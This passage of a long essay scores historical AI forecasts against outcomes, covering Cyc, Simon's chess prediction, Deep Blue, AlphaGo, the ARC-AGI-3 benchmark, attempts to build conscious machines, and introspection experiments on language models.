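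It is less clear that Lenat was overconfident. In 1995 he wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had begun "knowing we had little chance of success". That is a recollection, and the 1985 plan gives no odds. But the plan does state what would count as failure at each stage, which makes its forecasts unusually easy to check. For example, each new article at the time required dozens of new common-sense concepts, and the team guessed that this would eventually fall to one for every ten articles. If it did not fall, they would have to reconsider how they organised the knowledge.

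The opposite claim, that machines could not get common sense by learning from text, also failed. In 1985 Lenat and colleagues correctly wrote that the AI of the time could extract practically nothing from an encyclopedia's raw text. But in 1995 Lenat wrote that machine learning and language understanding "would probably never scale up" without a project like Cyc. The word "probably" makes this claim a little less wrong, but GPT-3 is the clearest counterexample. Its developers had trained it only to predict text, and it scored 88 percent on the Winograd sentences 25 years after Lenat's claim.

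Lenat also listed what Cyc would make possible, including automatic summaries of email, speech recognition that could reject a senseless sentence, and a word processor that would notice that Huck was resting his toes on a warm wooden "dock" and not a "sock". He wrote in 1995 that nobody knew whether such uses would need Cyc, and that "the question will be settled empirically". Language models now do all of these without Cyc.

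## Scoring the claims about games

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk, written with Allen Newell, that contained the most famous forecast about a game: within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. Simon also predicted that in the same period a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. His fourth prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of such programs.

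### Simon and Newell's four predictions

Conversable Economist, an economics blog, reprints long passages from the talk, but its version of the fourth prediction ends at "qualitative statements". Psychologists had always made qualitative statements, so in that form the prediction could hardly have failed. The passages also show how little evidence Simon had. One computer played "a pretty fair game of checkers", several had been programmed with the rudiments of chess, and one at the University of Illinois composed music in the style of Palestrina. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful programs of this kind.

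| Prediction for 1967 | Test | First met | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | Beats the reigning champion in a match | 1997 | 40 ÷ 10 = 4 |
| Important new theorem | Finds a proof that mathematicians had sought | 1996, or 2026 at the latest | 3.9 to 6.9 |
| Music of aesthetic value | Critics accept it | 1997, on a generous reading | 4 |
| Theories as programs | Most theories in psychology take this form | Not yet | at least 6.9 |

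Computers cannot compete for the official chess title, so beating the champion is the closest test. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½ over six games in May 1997.

For the theorem, the earlier date is 1996, when William McCune's program EQP solved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. If that result is considered too minor, the later date is 2026, when OpenAI produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow. The date for music, 1997, is less well supported. An audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's program EMI for real Bach that year, but the piece was not judged by a panel of critics.

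Simon and Newell wrote their own psychological theories as programs. The citation for their Turing Award, printed with Newell and Simon (1976), mentions theories of problem solving, verbal learning and inductive behaviour. Many cognitive psychologists later did the same, but most theories of personality, emotion and social life are still stated in words.

All four predictions came from the belief that researchers now understood heuristics, the rules of thumb people use to find solutions without trying every possibility. Their failures therefore amount to roughly one error.

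In Rapaport and Simon (1998), an email exchange about where the chess prediction had appeared, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. Hans Berliner, a chess master who took his doctorate at Simon's university, recalled that Simon used to tell him such predictions spurred a field towards important goals, and would point to Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* reprints Berliner's recollection.

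This may be a good reason to announce a goal, but it does not make the predicted date more accurate, and Leonardo gave no date. Berliner had laughed at the chess prediction from the start. He had read about the program behind it, which had never played a tournament game and had serious weaknesses even against players with some reputation. So there was good evidence against a ten-year deadline at the time, at least for someone who knew chess well.

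### How Deep Blue chose a move

A chess program looks ahead by building a tree of possibilities. It tries each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply. It cannot follow every branch to the end of the game. Claude Shannon estimated that there are 10¹²⁰ possible games, which Dr. Dobb's notes is more than the number of atoms in the known universe. So the program stops at some depth and applies a scoring function to each position it has reached. A crude function just counts material, with a pawn worth 1, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The program then works backwards, assuming that each player will choose their own best move, and plays the move with the best guaranteed score.

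Alpha-beta pruning lets a chess program ignore much of the tree of possible moves without changing the score of the move it chooses. Suppose the program has found a move that leaves it a pawn ahead whatever the opponent does. It then considers a second move, and the first reply it examines wins the program's queen for nothing. The second move is already worse than the first, so the program need not examine any other replies to it.

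A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four half-moves ahead (two by each player) without pruning means scoring 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, positions. If the program always examines the best moves first, pruning reduces this to 2,449. In that ideal case, the program can search about twice as deep with the same amount of work.

Researchers knew all of this by the end of the 1950s, and Newell and Simon were among several people who independently invented forms of pruning. What remained was mostly laborious engineering. The strongest program of 1978 examined about 3,000 positions a second, while Deep Blue, with hundreds of specially built chips, examined about 200 million. That is 67,000 times as many, but the tree grows so fast that even with ideal pruning the extra speed adds only about six half-moves of depth. IBM's engineers also spent years refining a scoring function with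 about 8,000 features, with help from grandmasters. Unlike the vision researchers of 1966, who lacked a basic method, Simon had most of the method for chess but badly underestimated the work.

### What the victory said about thinking

Simon had wanted a chess program to do more than play well. In their 1958 paper, Newell, Shaw and Simon treated chess programs as a sign of progress in understanding intelligent mechanisms. Their own program tried to imitate how grandmasters choose moves, and took more than an hour per move.

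Berliner later worked on how people see a chessboard. Strong players could look at a position for two seconds and rebuild it almost perfectly from memory. They might put a bishop on the wrong square but still on the diagonal that mattered, so they seemed to remember what a piece was doing as well as where it stood. Deep Blue's strength came instead from examining vast numbers of positions that no grandmaster would consider, and it could do nothing except play chess.

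So machines achieved the task, but the inference from chess to general intelligence failed. John McCarthy pointed out that human players, like chess programs, use something like alpha-beta pruning, but several of the first chess programmers, including Alan Turing and Shannon, did not notice it. He concluded that people are not very good at identifying the heuristics they use. If so, a researcher's sense of how people play chess was a poor guide to how long a chess program would take to build.

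### David Levy's bet

In 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat McCarthy in a friendly game at a conference party. McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that none would, and others later joined the bet against Levy.

Levy's bet was a much better forecast than most in the history of AI because it named the opponent and the deadline, both sides agreed on what would count, and the loser had to pay. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy saw no point in playing a formal challenge match until 1977 because no program was good enough.

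In August 1978 Levy played CHESS 4.7 in Toronto. The program ran on a powerful computer in Minnesota and sent its moves over an open telephone line. Levy won by 3½ to 1½, as The Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)* records, but he drew one game and lost another, and no International Master had done either against a computer before. He lost after trying a sharp and dubious opening. A biography on PaperBackSwap quotes him as writing that he had been right in 1968, but that his opponent was "very, very much stronger than I had thought possible".

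He then changed his mind about the longer term. In an Omni magazine interview excerpted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he said he was now sure that a computer would become world champion, though ten years earlier he would have answered "Nonsense" to the idea. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts at a 1984 computing conference could not agree whether a machine would ever beat the best human player. Deep Blue did so 13 years later.

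Levy won a second, five-year bet in 1984 by beating the program Cray Blitz 4–0. In 1989 he lost 0–4 to Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, and its programmers collected a $5,000 prize that he and Omni had put up. Levy had not competed seriously for more than ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, so the score slightly overstates the program's strength. But Deep Thought was also beating grandmasters, and it would probably have beaten Levy even if he had been in practice.

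If 1989 counts as the year McCarthy's forecast was fulfilled, its overrun ratio is 21 ÷ 10, or 2.1. Levy's forecast has no ratio because he predicted only what would not happen by 1978. He was right with 11 years to spare, but this gave him no special insight into later matches. In 1996 he told Popular Science that he was positive Kasparov could beat Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov lost the first game but won the match 4–2, then lost the rematch the following year.

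### Go and the hundred-year forecast

Sceptics soon pointed to Go, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. *Notch one more for computers* recalls that two months after Kasparov's defeat, the New York Times printed a forecast that it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or even longer. The forecast came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who played the game and thought a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months.

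He was right about the programs of 1997. A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves, so looking four half-moves ahead gives 250⁴, or 3.9 billion, positions, roughly 2,600 times as many as in chess. The lack of a good scoring function was a bigger problem, because searching deeper does not help much if the program cannot tell good positions from bad ones. In chess, counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning. In Go, every stone is worth the same, and the score depends on which groups of stones will survive and how much territory they will hold, which may be decided by a fight fifty moves later.

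David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, told the same newspaper that brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless" for the game and that a program would have to play "smart like a person".

Around 2006 researchers found a partial way round the problem, called Monte Carlo tree search. Their programs judged a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it to the end and counting how often each side won. They used the results to decide which branches to explore further. In March 2013 the program Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a former Japanese champion, after he gave it a four-stone head start. The next year it lost an even match to Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a strong amateur.

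AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, added learned judgement. One neural network learned to predict experts' moves from about 30 million positions, and then improved by playing against versions of itself. A second network learned, from games the program had played against itself, to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, the program combined them as follows:

1. The first network picked out a small number of moves worth considering.
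2. The program followed those moves down the tree.
3. At each new position it averaged the second network's estimate with the result of a quick game played to the end.
4. It passed the averages back up the tree, so that promising lines received more search.
5. When time ran out, it played the move it had explored most.

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, and that October DeepMind described a version trained only by playing against itself, as *Computer Go* recounts. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in its match against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did in its match against Kasparov.

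If Hut's forecast meant 2097, its overrun ratio is 19 ÷ 100, or 0.19. That is as large an error as a ratio of 5.3 in the other direction, and proportionally larger than Simon's. The difference is greater in years, with Hut off by 81 and Simon by 30. Hut did soften his claim with "may", and he was not an AI researcher. But Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, was as expert as anyone. In 2014 he told Wired magazine that a win over a top professional without a head start was perhaps ten years away, though he added that he did not like making predictions. It took two years, a ratio of 0.2.

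Fotland's view has held up better, because he said what Go programs lacked and didn't predict when they would get it. AlphaGo did need something like a player's feel for a position, though it also used search. Fotland told the New York Times (*In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future*, 2002) that a strong Go program would teach researchers more about making computers think like people than chess had. He was partly right, since learned pattern recognition turned out to be useful far beyond Go, whereas Deep Blue's chips were useful only for chess. But AlphaGo could only play Go, and it practised on many more games than any person could play in a lifetime.

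After Simon's death in 2001, Berliner wrote that because brute force had succeeded, he doubted anyone would ever try to build a chess program that played in the human style. In 2017 DeepMind applied the new method to chess. Its program AlphaZero taught itself the game from the rules alone and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

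### Games whose rules are not given

AlphaZero was still given the rules. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet co-founded to measure general intelligence in machines, released a set of games that come with no rules, instructions or stated goal. A player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to work out everything else by experiment, including what counts as winning.

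In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) scores each level a model completes by dividing the number of actions a fairly good human player needed by the number the model needed, then squaring the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent for that level. Later levels count for more, so a model that finished only the first of five levels in every game, as efficiently as the person, would score 6.7 percent overall. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent.

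The foundation's statement that humans can solve all the games does not mean that every tester could. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

OpenAI complained mainly about the harness, the software that controls a model's input and memory. The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of a long game. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

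The ARC Prize Foundation now reports results on two setups, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The standard setup gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. This shows how well a model can manage its own memory and allows a fair comparison between companies' models. The other setup, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. It shows what the model can do with its developer's memory features.

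In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on the adapted one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2 percent. Scores on both setups have risen sharply since March, but anyone comparing models across those months should use only the standard figures.

The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human testers remember earlier thoughts without having to write them down. The adapter also gives no hints about the games, unlike some of the harnesses that made the foundation wary at launch. One of those harnesses raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. With the adapter, September's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain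 more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

It is less clear what the low scores in March measured. *DiG-bench* (2026), a test of discovery in text-based games, included a side experiment with five games that imitated the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 percent on the official test, cleared every level of all five. Some of the original puzzles are spatial, so the copies were not exact and may have been easier. Still, the result suggests that much of the difficulty lay in reading the grid rather than in working out unknown rules. The foundation had argued that perception was not the limit, since a model could succeed on the same grids with the right harness, but the harness may help by converting the grid into a form that is easier for the model to read.

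Chollet has recalled saying at the launch that leading models would master the test in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it. They took about six months on the adapted setup, a ratio of actual to predicted time of 0.5. His forecast is still open on the standard setup.

The foundation calls the results meaningful progress but does not repeat the old inference from chess. It does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence, because most of life lacks the games' fixed rules and definite endings. Early experience with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra supports that caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that the model could solve extremely hard problems but had great trouble working out what its user wanted.

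## Scoring the claims about building consciousness

People who try to build a conscious machine have no test as clear as whether a chess program beats the champion. This is partly because "consciousness" can mean two things. The first, which philosophers call access consciousness, is a function: a system makes some of its information available to all its parts, or keeps a model of its own states and uses it. The second, phenomenal consciousness, is experience, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to taste coffee.

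Psychologists study awareness in people mostly by asking them. For example, a green flash at the edge of someone's vision may make them more likely to say "green" when asked for a colour, even though they were never aware of the flash. Asking is much less useful with a machine, because a programmer can make it report anything. As Bryson (2009) noted, almost anyone who owns a computer can make it type "I am conscious".

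A scorer can judge a claim about function by inspecting the system, but believers and doubters don't agree on what would settle a claim about experience. The scorer therefore can't calculate an overrun ratio for claims about experience.

### McCarthy's self-aware robots

John McCarthy's proposal in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995) concerned function only. It defined a program's consciousness of self as having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes. A robot needs such facts for ordinary jobs. For instance, it must often conclude that it cannot answer a question from memory and should look elsewhere.

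That is difficult because failing to find an answer does not prove that none exists. McCarthy adapted an idea from the logician Kurt Gödel. If the robot's knowledge is consistent with both a statement and its denial, it does not settle whether the statement is true. A robot that knows only that a friend is at home could use this test to establish that more thinking will not reveal whether the friend is sitting or standing.

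McCarthy set no date and did not call the work easy. He wrote that the self-knowledge a robot would need is "quite a lot", and that no program yet had all of it, though some had parts. McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, still expected human forms of self-awareness to be difficult to implement. He wrote formulas for a machine that knows it will notice when its battery runs low, and for one that knows it may not notice, perhaps because a sensor is broken.

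Some of this self-knowledge is very easy to build. Bryson pointed out that a programmer can have a suitably arranged program report exactly which instruction it is executing and what values it holds, which no person can do for a brain. If such access were enough for experience, engineers would have built conscious machines by accident decades ago. McCarthy's project did not depend on such access producing experience. The revised abstract of McCarthy (1995) suggests that robots could show any human behaviour without qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red.

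### Aleksander's Magnus and the five axioms

Igor Aleksander, an engineer at Imperial College London, made bolder claims. His earlier machine, Wizard, could learn to output the name "Fred" when shown Fred's face, but it could not display the face. Its successor, Magnus, was a simulated neural network whose units also fed signals to one another, so it could settle into a learned pattern and display the face on a screen. Aleksander wrote in *The ghost in the machine* (Times Higher Education, 1994) that he could "know directly what it is like to be Magnus" because the screen showed everything Magnus was "thinking".

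The screen showed the state of the network, not "what it is like" to be the network. The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that someone could know everything about how a bat's brain works and still not know what it is like to be the bat. Aleksander was more modest in a radio interview that The Independent printed as *Master of the thinking machines*. He said an artificially conscious machine could converse with its user and "not have the sentience of a slug". If his claim is taken to be about function, his work on Magnus succeeded on a tiny scale. He compared the surface of the brain to a sheet a metre square, and Magnus to a quarter of a thumbnail.

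Aleksander then listed what he noticed when he examined his own consciousness, and asked what machinery could produce each item. Aleksander (2004), in *Models Consciousness*, gives five "axioms":

1. I am in the middle of a world "out there".
2. I can recall that world and imagine others.
3. I am conscious only of what I attend to.
4. I imagine future events and choose actions to get what I want.
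5. My emotions affect my decisions, and my decisions affect my emotions.

By 2004 Aleksander's group had a robot that met the first three axioms and, by his count, half of the fourth. A later system, VisAw, used more than 20,000 simulated neurons to build pictures of faces from small glimpses, and an on-screen label showed whether it was mainly seeing or imagining. Aleksander credited it with the first three axioms but conceded, in Robohub's *Machine consciousness* (2014), that it might not be possible to verify that VisAw was conscious.

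Aleksander had changed his mind about how much the mechanisms could prove. In his half of *Can machines ever be conscious?*, a 1996 debate with Lanier, he considered the objection that a mechanism might be necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. He called this "no more than a belief" and said philosophers had to show what was missing. By 2004 he thought his own axioms were probably necessary, but that a sufficient set might be very large and depend on the investigator. The later view seems right, and it leaves little reason to call any of these machines conscious. No one outside the project seems to have accepted that they are.

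### IDA and the global workspace

The most popular blueprint among engineers is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988. Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis used it to build IDA, a program for the US Navy. When a sailor's tour of duty ended, one of about 280 staff called detailers negotiated the next post. IDA was to do this by email, while keeping down moving costs and obeying some sixty policies. Franklin, in *An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work* (2003), describes the mechanism:

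1. Many small programs, called codelets, run at the same time, each with one narrow job.
2. Some codelets watch for events that need wider attention, such as a suitable job for the sailor. When one finds such an event, it forms a coalition with the codelets that hold the details.
3. Coalitions compete, and only one can win at a time.
4. IDA broadcasts the winner's information to every codelet.
5. Any codelet that can use the information responds, which may start a new round of competition.

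One codelet might propose a job because the move is cheap. If no other codelet objects or proposes a different job in time, a timekeeper marks the job as one to offer. If two codelets keep proposing rival jobs, each repeated proposal is weaker and the timekeeper allows less time, so the exchange ends.

According to global workspace theory, information is conscious when it is in the workspace. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives the example of remembering the name "Zhuangzi". Once the name comes to mind, a person can say it, type it, picture Zhuangzi or use the name to decipher a handwritten note.

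By 2003 IDA could do everything a detailer did except write the final orders. But the Navy had redirected the project after two years, and IDA never dealt with sailors looking for a post, only with detailers playing them in tests. Robohub later published Aleksander's statement that IDA "completely replaced" the human agent, but Franklin's first-hand account is better evidence.

Franklin put "conscious" in quotation marks and meant only that IDA implemented the theory. In an abstract titled *"Conscious" Software Agents*, he asked how anyone would support or deny the claim that IDA was truly conscious. Aleksander reports that Baars and Franklin later argued that IDA was conscious because it had the processes without which a human could not be conscious. Aleksander was a very sympathetic outsider, but he remained sceptical.

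Franklin also made a claim about function that can be scored. He wrote that IDA's technology, "with additional knowledge engineering", could automate the work of any human information agent, including travel agents, loan officers and customer service staff. He assumed that only laborious, routine work remained. Companies now automate much of what these agents did, but with language models rather than hand-built codelets, so the claim failed much as Lenat's claim for Cyc did.

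His other forecast, in a 2003 passage that appears in the University at Buffalo's *Franklin quotes* (2009), was that people would simply assume that sufficiently capable and communicative machines were conscious, and that the issue would "no longer be relevant". When Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 Americans for a study published in 2024, about two thirds gave ChatGPT at least some chance of having experiences. The first part of the forecast has partly come true, but the issue is more contested now than it was in 2003.

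### The Conscious Turing Machine

The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum turned the global workspace into mathematics. Blum and Blum (2020), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness*, defined a Conscious Turing Machine, which they also called a Conscious AI. Its many processors each submit a piece of information with a weight that expresses its importance. The pieces meet in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. A piece with weight *a* beats one with weight *b* with probability

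a ÷ (a + b)

and the winner carries the combined weight, a + b, into the next round. Suppose four pieces have weights 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the last meets the third first, it wins with probability 4/7, and then wins the final with probability 7/10, which makes 4/10 overall. If it meets the first piece instead, the calculation is 4/5 × 5/10, which is also 4/10. Each piece wins in proportion to its weight, wherever it starts. The machine then broadcasts the winner to all the processors, and the Blums call their receiving it conscious attention.

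A student could program a small tournament of this kind. The Blums say a machine needs more than this to have what they call the feeling of consciousness, including a model of the world in which the machine represents itself. They proposed judging their definitions by how well the definitions match common intuitions, how much they explain and how well they agree with scientific evidence. These criteria are reasonable for judging a theory of human consciousness, but they cannot establish that a machine fitting the definitions feels anything.

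*AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (Blum and Blum, 2024) makes a very strong claim in its title but sets no deadline. It presents a formal model rather than a working machine, so outsiders had nothing to accept as conscious.

### Graziano's attention schema

The most explicit claim of ease came from Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton. If his theory is correct, he wrote, "consciousness is buildable with current technology". Graziano (2017), in *The Attention Schema Theory*, began from the body schema, the simplified model of the body that the brain uses to control movement. He applied the same idea to attention:

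1. A robot holding an apple has a model of the apple and a model of its own body, so it can report that it is holding an apple.
2. It also processes some signals more deeply than others. The apple may win this competition, or lose it to a sandwich or a bear.
3. To control where its processing goes, the robot builds a simplified model of its own attention, the attention schema.
4. The schema leaves out the machinery, just as the body schema leaves out tendons and muscle fibres.
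5. When someone asks about its mental relationship to the apple, the robot consults the schema and describes a non-physical awareness inside it.
6. Nothing in the schema indicates that it is only a model, so the robot insists that the description is literally true.

Graziano stated plainly that his theory explains why a brain claims to have experience and cannot tell the difference between having it and only claiming to, but not how anyone has it. In *The Attention Schema Theory of Consciousness*, he counts this as a strength, because he has to explain only the machine's claim and not how a mechanism produces feeling. Readers who are sure that there is a feeling to explain will think he has left out the main thing.

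He criticised rival theories partly because machines built on them would have no reason to claim to have experiences, and observed that complex technology "has not announced its consciousness yet". Language models have since claimed to be conscious. By his own standard this is weak evidence, because he excluded a phone that plays a recording and required the claim to come from a model of attention that exists beneath language. A language model may simply have learned what people write about themselves. According to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers considered such claims, along with models' conversational skill and general intelligence, and concluded that none of these was yet strong evidence of consciousness.

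In *Understanding Consciousness by Building It*, Graziano and Webb urged AI experts to try building the whole machine, but researchers built something much smaller. One group found that a simulated form of attention was easier to control with an internal model than without one. In 2021 Andrew Wilterson and Graziano trained a simulated player to catch a ball, and it did much better with an attention schema. Both results support the claim that a schema is useful for control, but nobody seems to have accepted either program as conscious.

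Graziano's best guess was that artificial consciousness would arrive "within the next century", or by 2117. This conflicts less than it seems to with his bolder claim about "current technology", because that claim depended on his theory being right, and he admitted that the theory was not yet a blueprint.

In an earlier forecast, from 2001, Giorgio Buttazzo named 2029 as a possible date for reaching the conditions necessary for conscious machines. He extrapolated the growth of memory in personal computers to about five million gigabytes, enough to store a number for every connection in a human brain. Personal computers still have far less memory than that, but in 2024 companies were building clusters of 100,000 AI processors with 80 gigabytes each, or eight million gigabytes in total. If a cluster counts, the ratio of actual to predicted time is 23 ÷ 28, or 0.8. His hardware condition was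 then met early, but this does almost nothing to settle whether any machine is conscious.

### From a simple mechanism to an easy faculty

The bolder of these claims rest on the argument that consciousness must be easy to build because its mechanism is simple. This argument assumes that the mechanism is sufficient for experience. Computational functionalists accept a version of this assumption, holding that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, whatever the machine is made of.

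In their best argument, which Chalmers developed, someone's neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person would behave the same way and still say that colours look as vivid as ever. If experience depended on living tissue, it would have to fade or vanish at some point without the person noticing, which is hard to believe.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation is not sufficient for it. Someone with this view can reply that the thought experiment assumes what it should prove. Neurons respond to chemicals and keep themselves alive as well as passing on signals, so perhaps no chip could do exactly the same job. Another reply is that simulating a process need not reproduce its effects, since a simulated storm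 makes nothing wet. Functionalists answer that a simulated calculation is a calculation, and that their opponents should say which property of living cells matters, and why.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to physical causal structure instead. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Two circuits that give the same output for every input can differ in Φ, because one with feedback loops can have a positive value, while one in which signals only travel forwards has zero. On this view, a digital computer perfectly simulating a brain would have little or no consciousness, because its chips are wired differently from the brain.

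The theory's defenders can argue that experience is a real property of physical things, so the wiring should matter. Its critics reply that no behavioural test could distinguish the two circuits. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, which many readers took as a reason to reject the theory.

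Even functionalism does not imply that consciousness is easy to build. Some of its supporters think the known mechanisms are incomplete. Murray Shanahan, in *Global Access, Embodiment, and the Conscious Subject*, provisionally endorsed the workspace theory but argued that it was not a full account of the conscious subject. Daniel Dennett, in *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot*, thought it unlikely that anyone would ever make a robot conscious in just the way humans are, though perhaps only for practical reasons, such as the effort involved.

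### Counting indicators

In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues tried to assess AI systems for consciousness without first settling which theory of it is right. They adopted computational functionalism as a working hypothesis and derived 14 "indicator properties", mostly from five scientific theories. The workspace theory, for example, supplied four: specialised modules that run in parallel, a workspace of limited capacity, a broadcast to all modules, and attention that depends on the system's current state. The team then looked for each property in the design of existing AI systems, which avoids relying on the systems' statements about themselves.

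According to the summary in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), the team concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building a system that satisfied the indicators. The second conclusion is about function and does not imply that a system with all 14 properties would have experience.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the right computations are sufficient for experience and, if they are, a 40 percent chance that the workspace theory identifies them. They should then give a machine with a full workspace a 20 percent chance of being conscious by that route (0.5 × 0.4). Someone who starts with 5 percent instead of 50, and keeps the 40 percent, should give the same machine a 2 percent chance. Engineers can add indicators of consciousness, but they cannot tell by inspecting the machine whether the right computations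 are sufficient for experience.

A paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* presented a later version of the method and argued that it could accommodate other theories too. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) accepts that indicators can be evidence but argues that they leave open whether there is a subject at all, and where it begins and ends. Language models make this a practical question, because one trained network can hold thousands of conversations at once, and it is unclear whether that would be one subject, thousands or none.

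### Introspection in language models

McCarthy wanted a robot's designers to give it facts about its own mind. Nobody designs language models that way. An engineer can read every number inside the network, but the model's answers about itself don't necessarily reflect those numbers. Recent experiments have tested whether they ever do.

In October 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published a study comparing models' reports with internal states he had set himself. He recorded a model's activity while it read text illustrating a concept, such as words in capital letters, and subtracted its activity for ordinary text to get a pattern that stood for the concept. He then added this pattern to the model's activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it named the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred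 the injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best setting. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. When researchers injected the capitals pattern, it reported a thought related to loudness or shouting.

In another test, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activity, it more often said it had meant the word and invented a reason. The model therefore seems to have checked its earlier internal state as well as rereading the text.

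Studies in 2026 found that this ability is real but crude. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the injection experiment with large open models. The models could often tell that something unusual had happened but not what it was, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". A model's denials can be as unreliable as its claims. Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues studied an open model with 32 billion parameters that almost always denied any injection, although its internal activity contained clear signs of one. When the researchers explained in the prompt how such introspection could work, detection rose from 0.3 percent to nearly 40 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

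Reports of experience change just as easily. In 2025 Cameron Berg and colleagues altered internal features of a Llama model that were associated with deception and role-play. The model produced claims of experience in 96 percent of trials when they suppressed these features, and in 16 percent when they strengthened them. Suppressing the features may have made the model's answers more honest, or it may have weakened the effect of its training to talk like an assistant and left it repeating what people say about themselves. Lindsey could check his models' answers because he knew which pattern he had injected, but Berg's group could not do the same because nobody knows whether the model has experience.

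## Scoring the claims that a faculty would be hard or impossible

Sceptics of AI have made three different claims, which are easy to confuse. The first is that a particular method will not produce a faculty, as when Bar-Hillel argued that a program cannot choose the right sense of "pen" just by checking the nearby words. The second, much bolder, is that no digital machine will ever have the faculty. The third is only that the faculty will take a very long time to build, as when Piet Hut estimated that computers would need a hundred years to beat humans at Go.

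Claims about a method have mostly held up. Claims about all digital machines have failed whenever they could be tested and enough time has passed for a machine to succeed. Claims about time have a mixed record. ALPAC was right in 1966 that useful machine translation was not in sight, but Hut was far too pessimistic. These are famous cases rather than a random sample. Sceptics have often made more than one of these kinds of claim in the same text, so a scorer has to separate them.

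### Dreyfus on context, skill and ambiguity

Hubert Dreyfus wrote the most important early critique of AI, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He surveyed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found early success followed by unexpected difficulties in most of them. In 1960, for example, the builder of a program that proved geometry theorems wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but they were not doing so by 1963. Another scientist praised the same program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who wrote in about AD 300.

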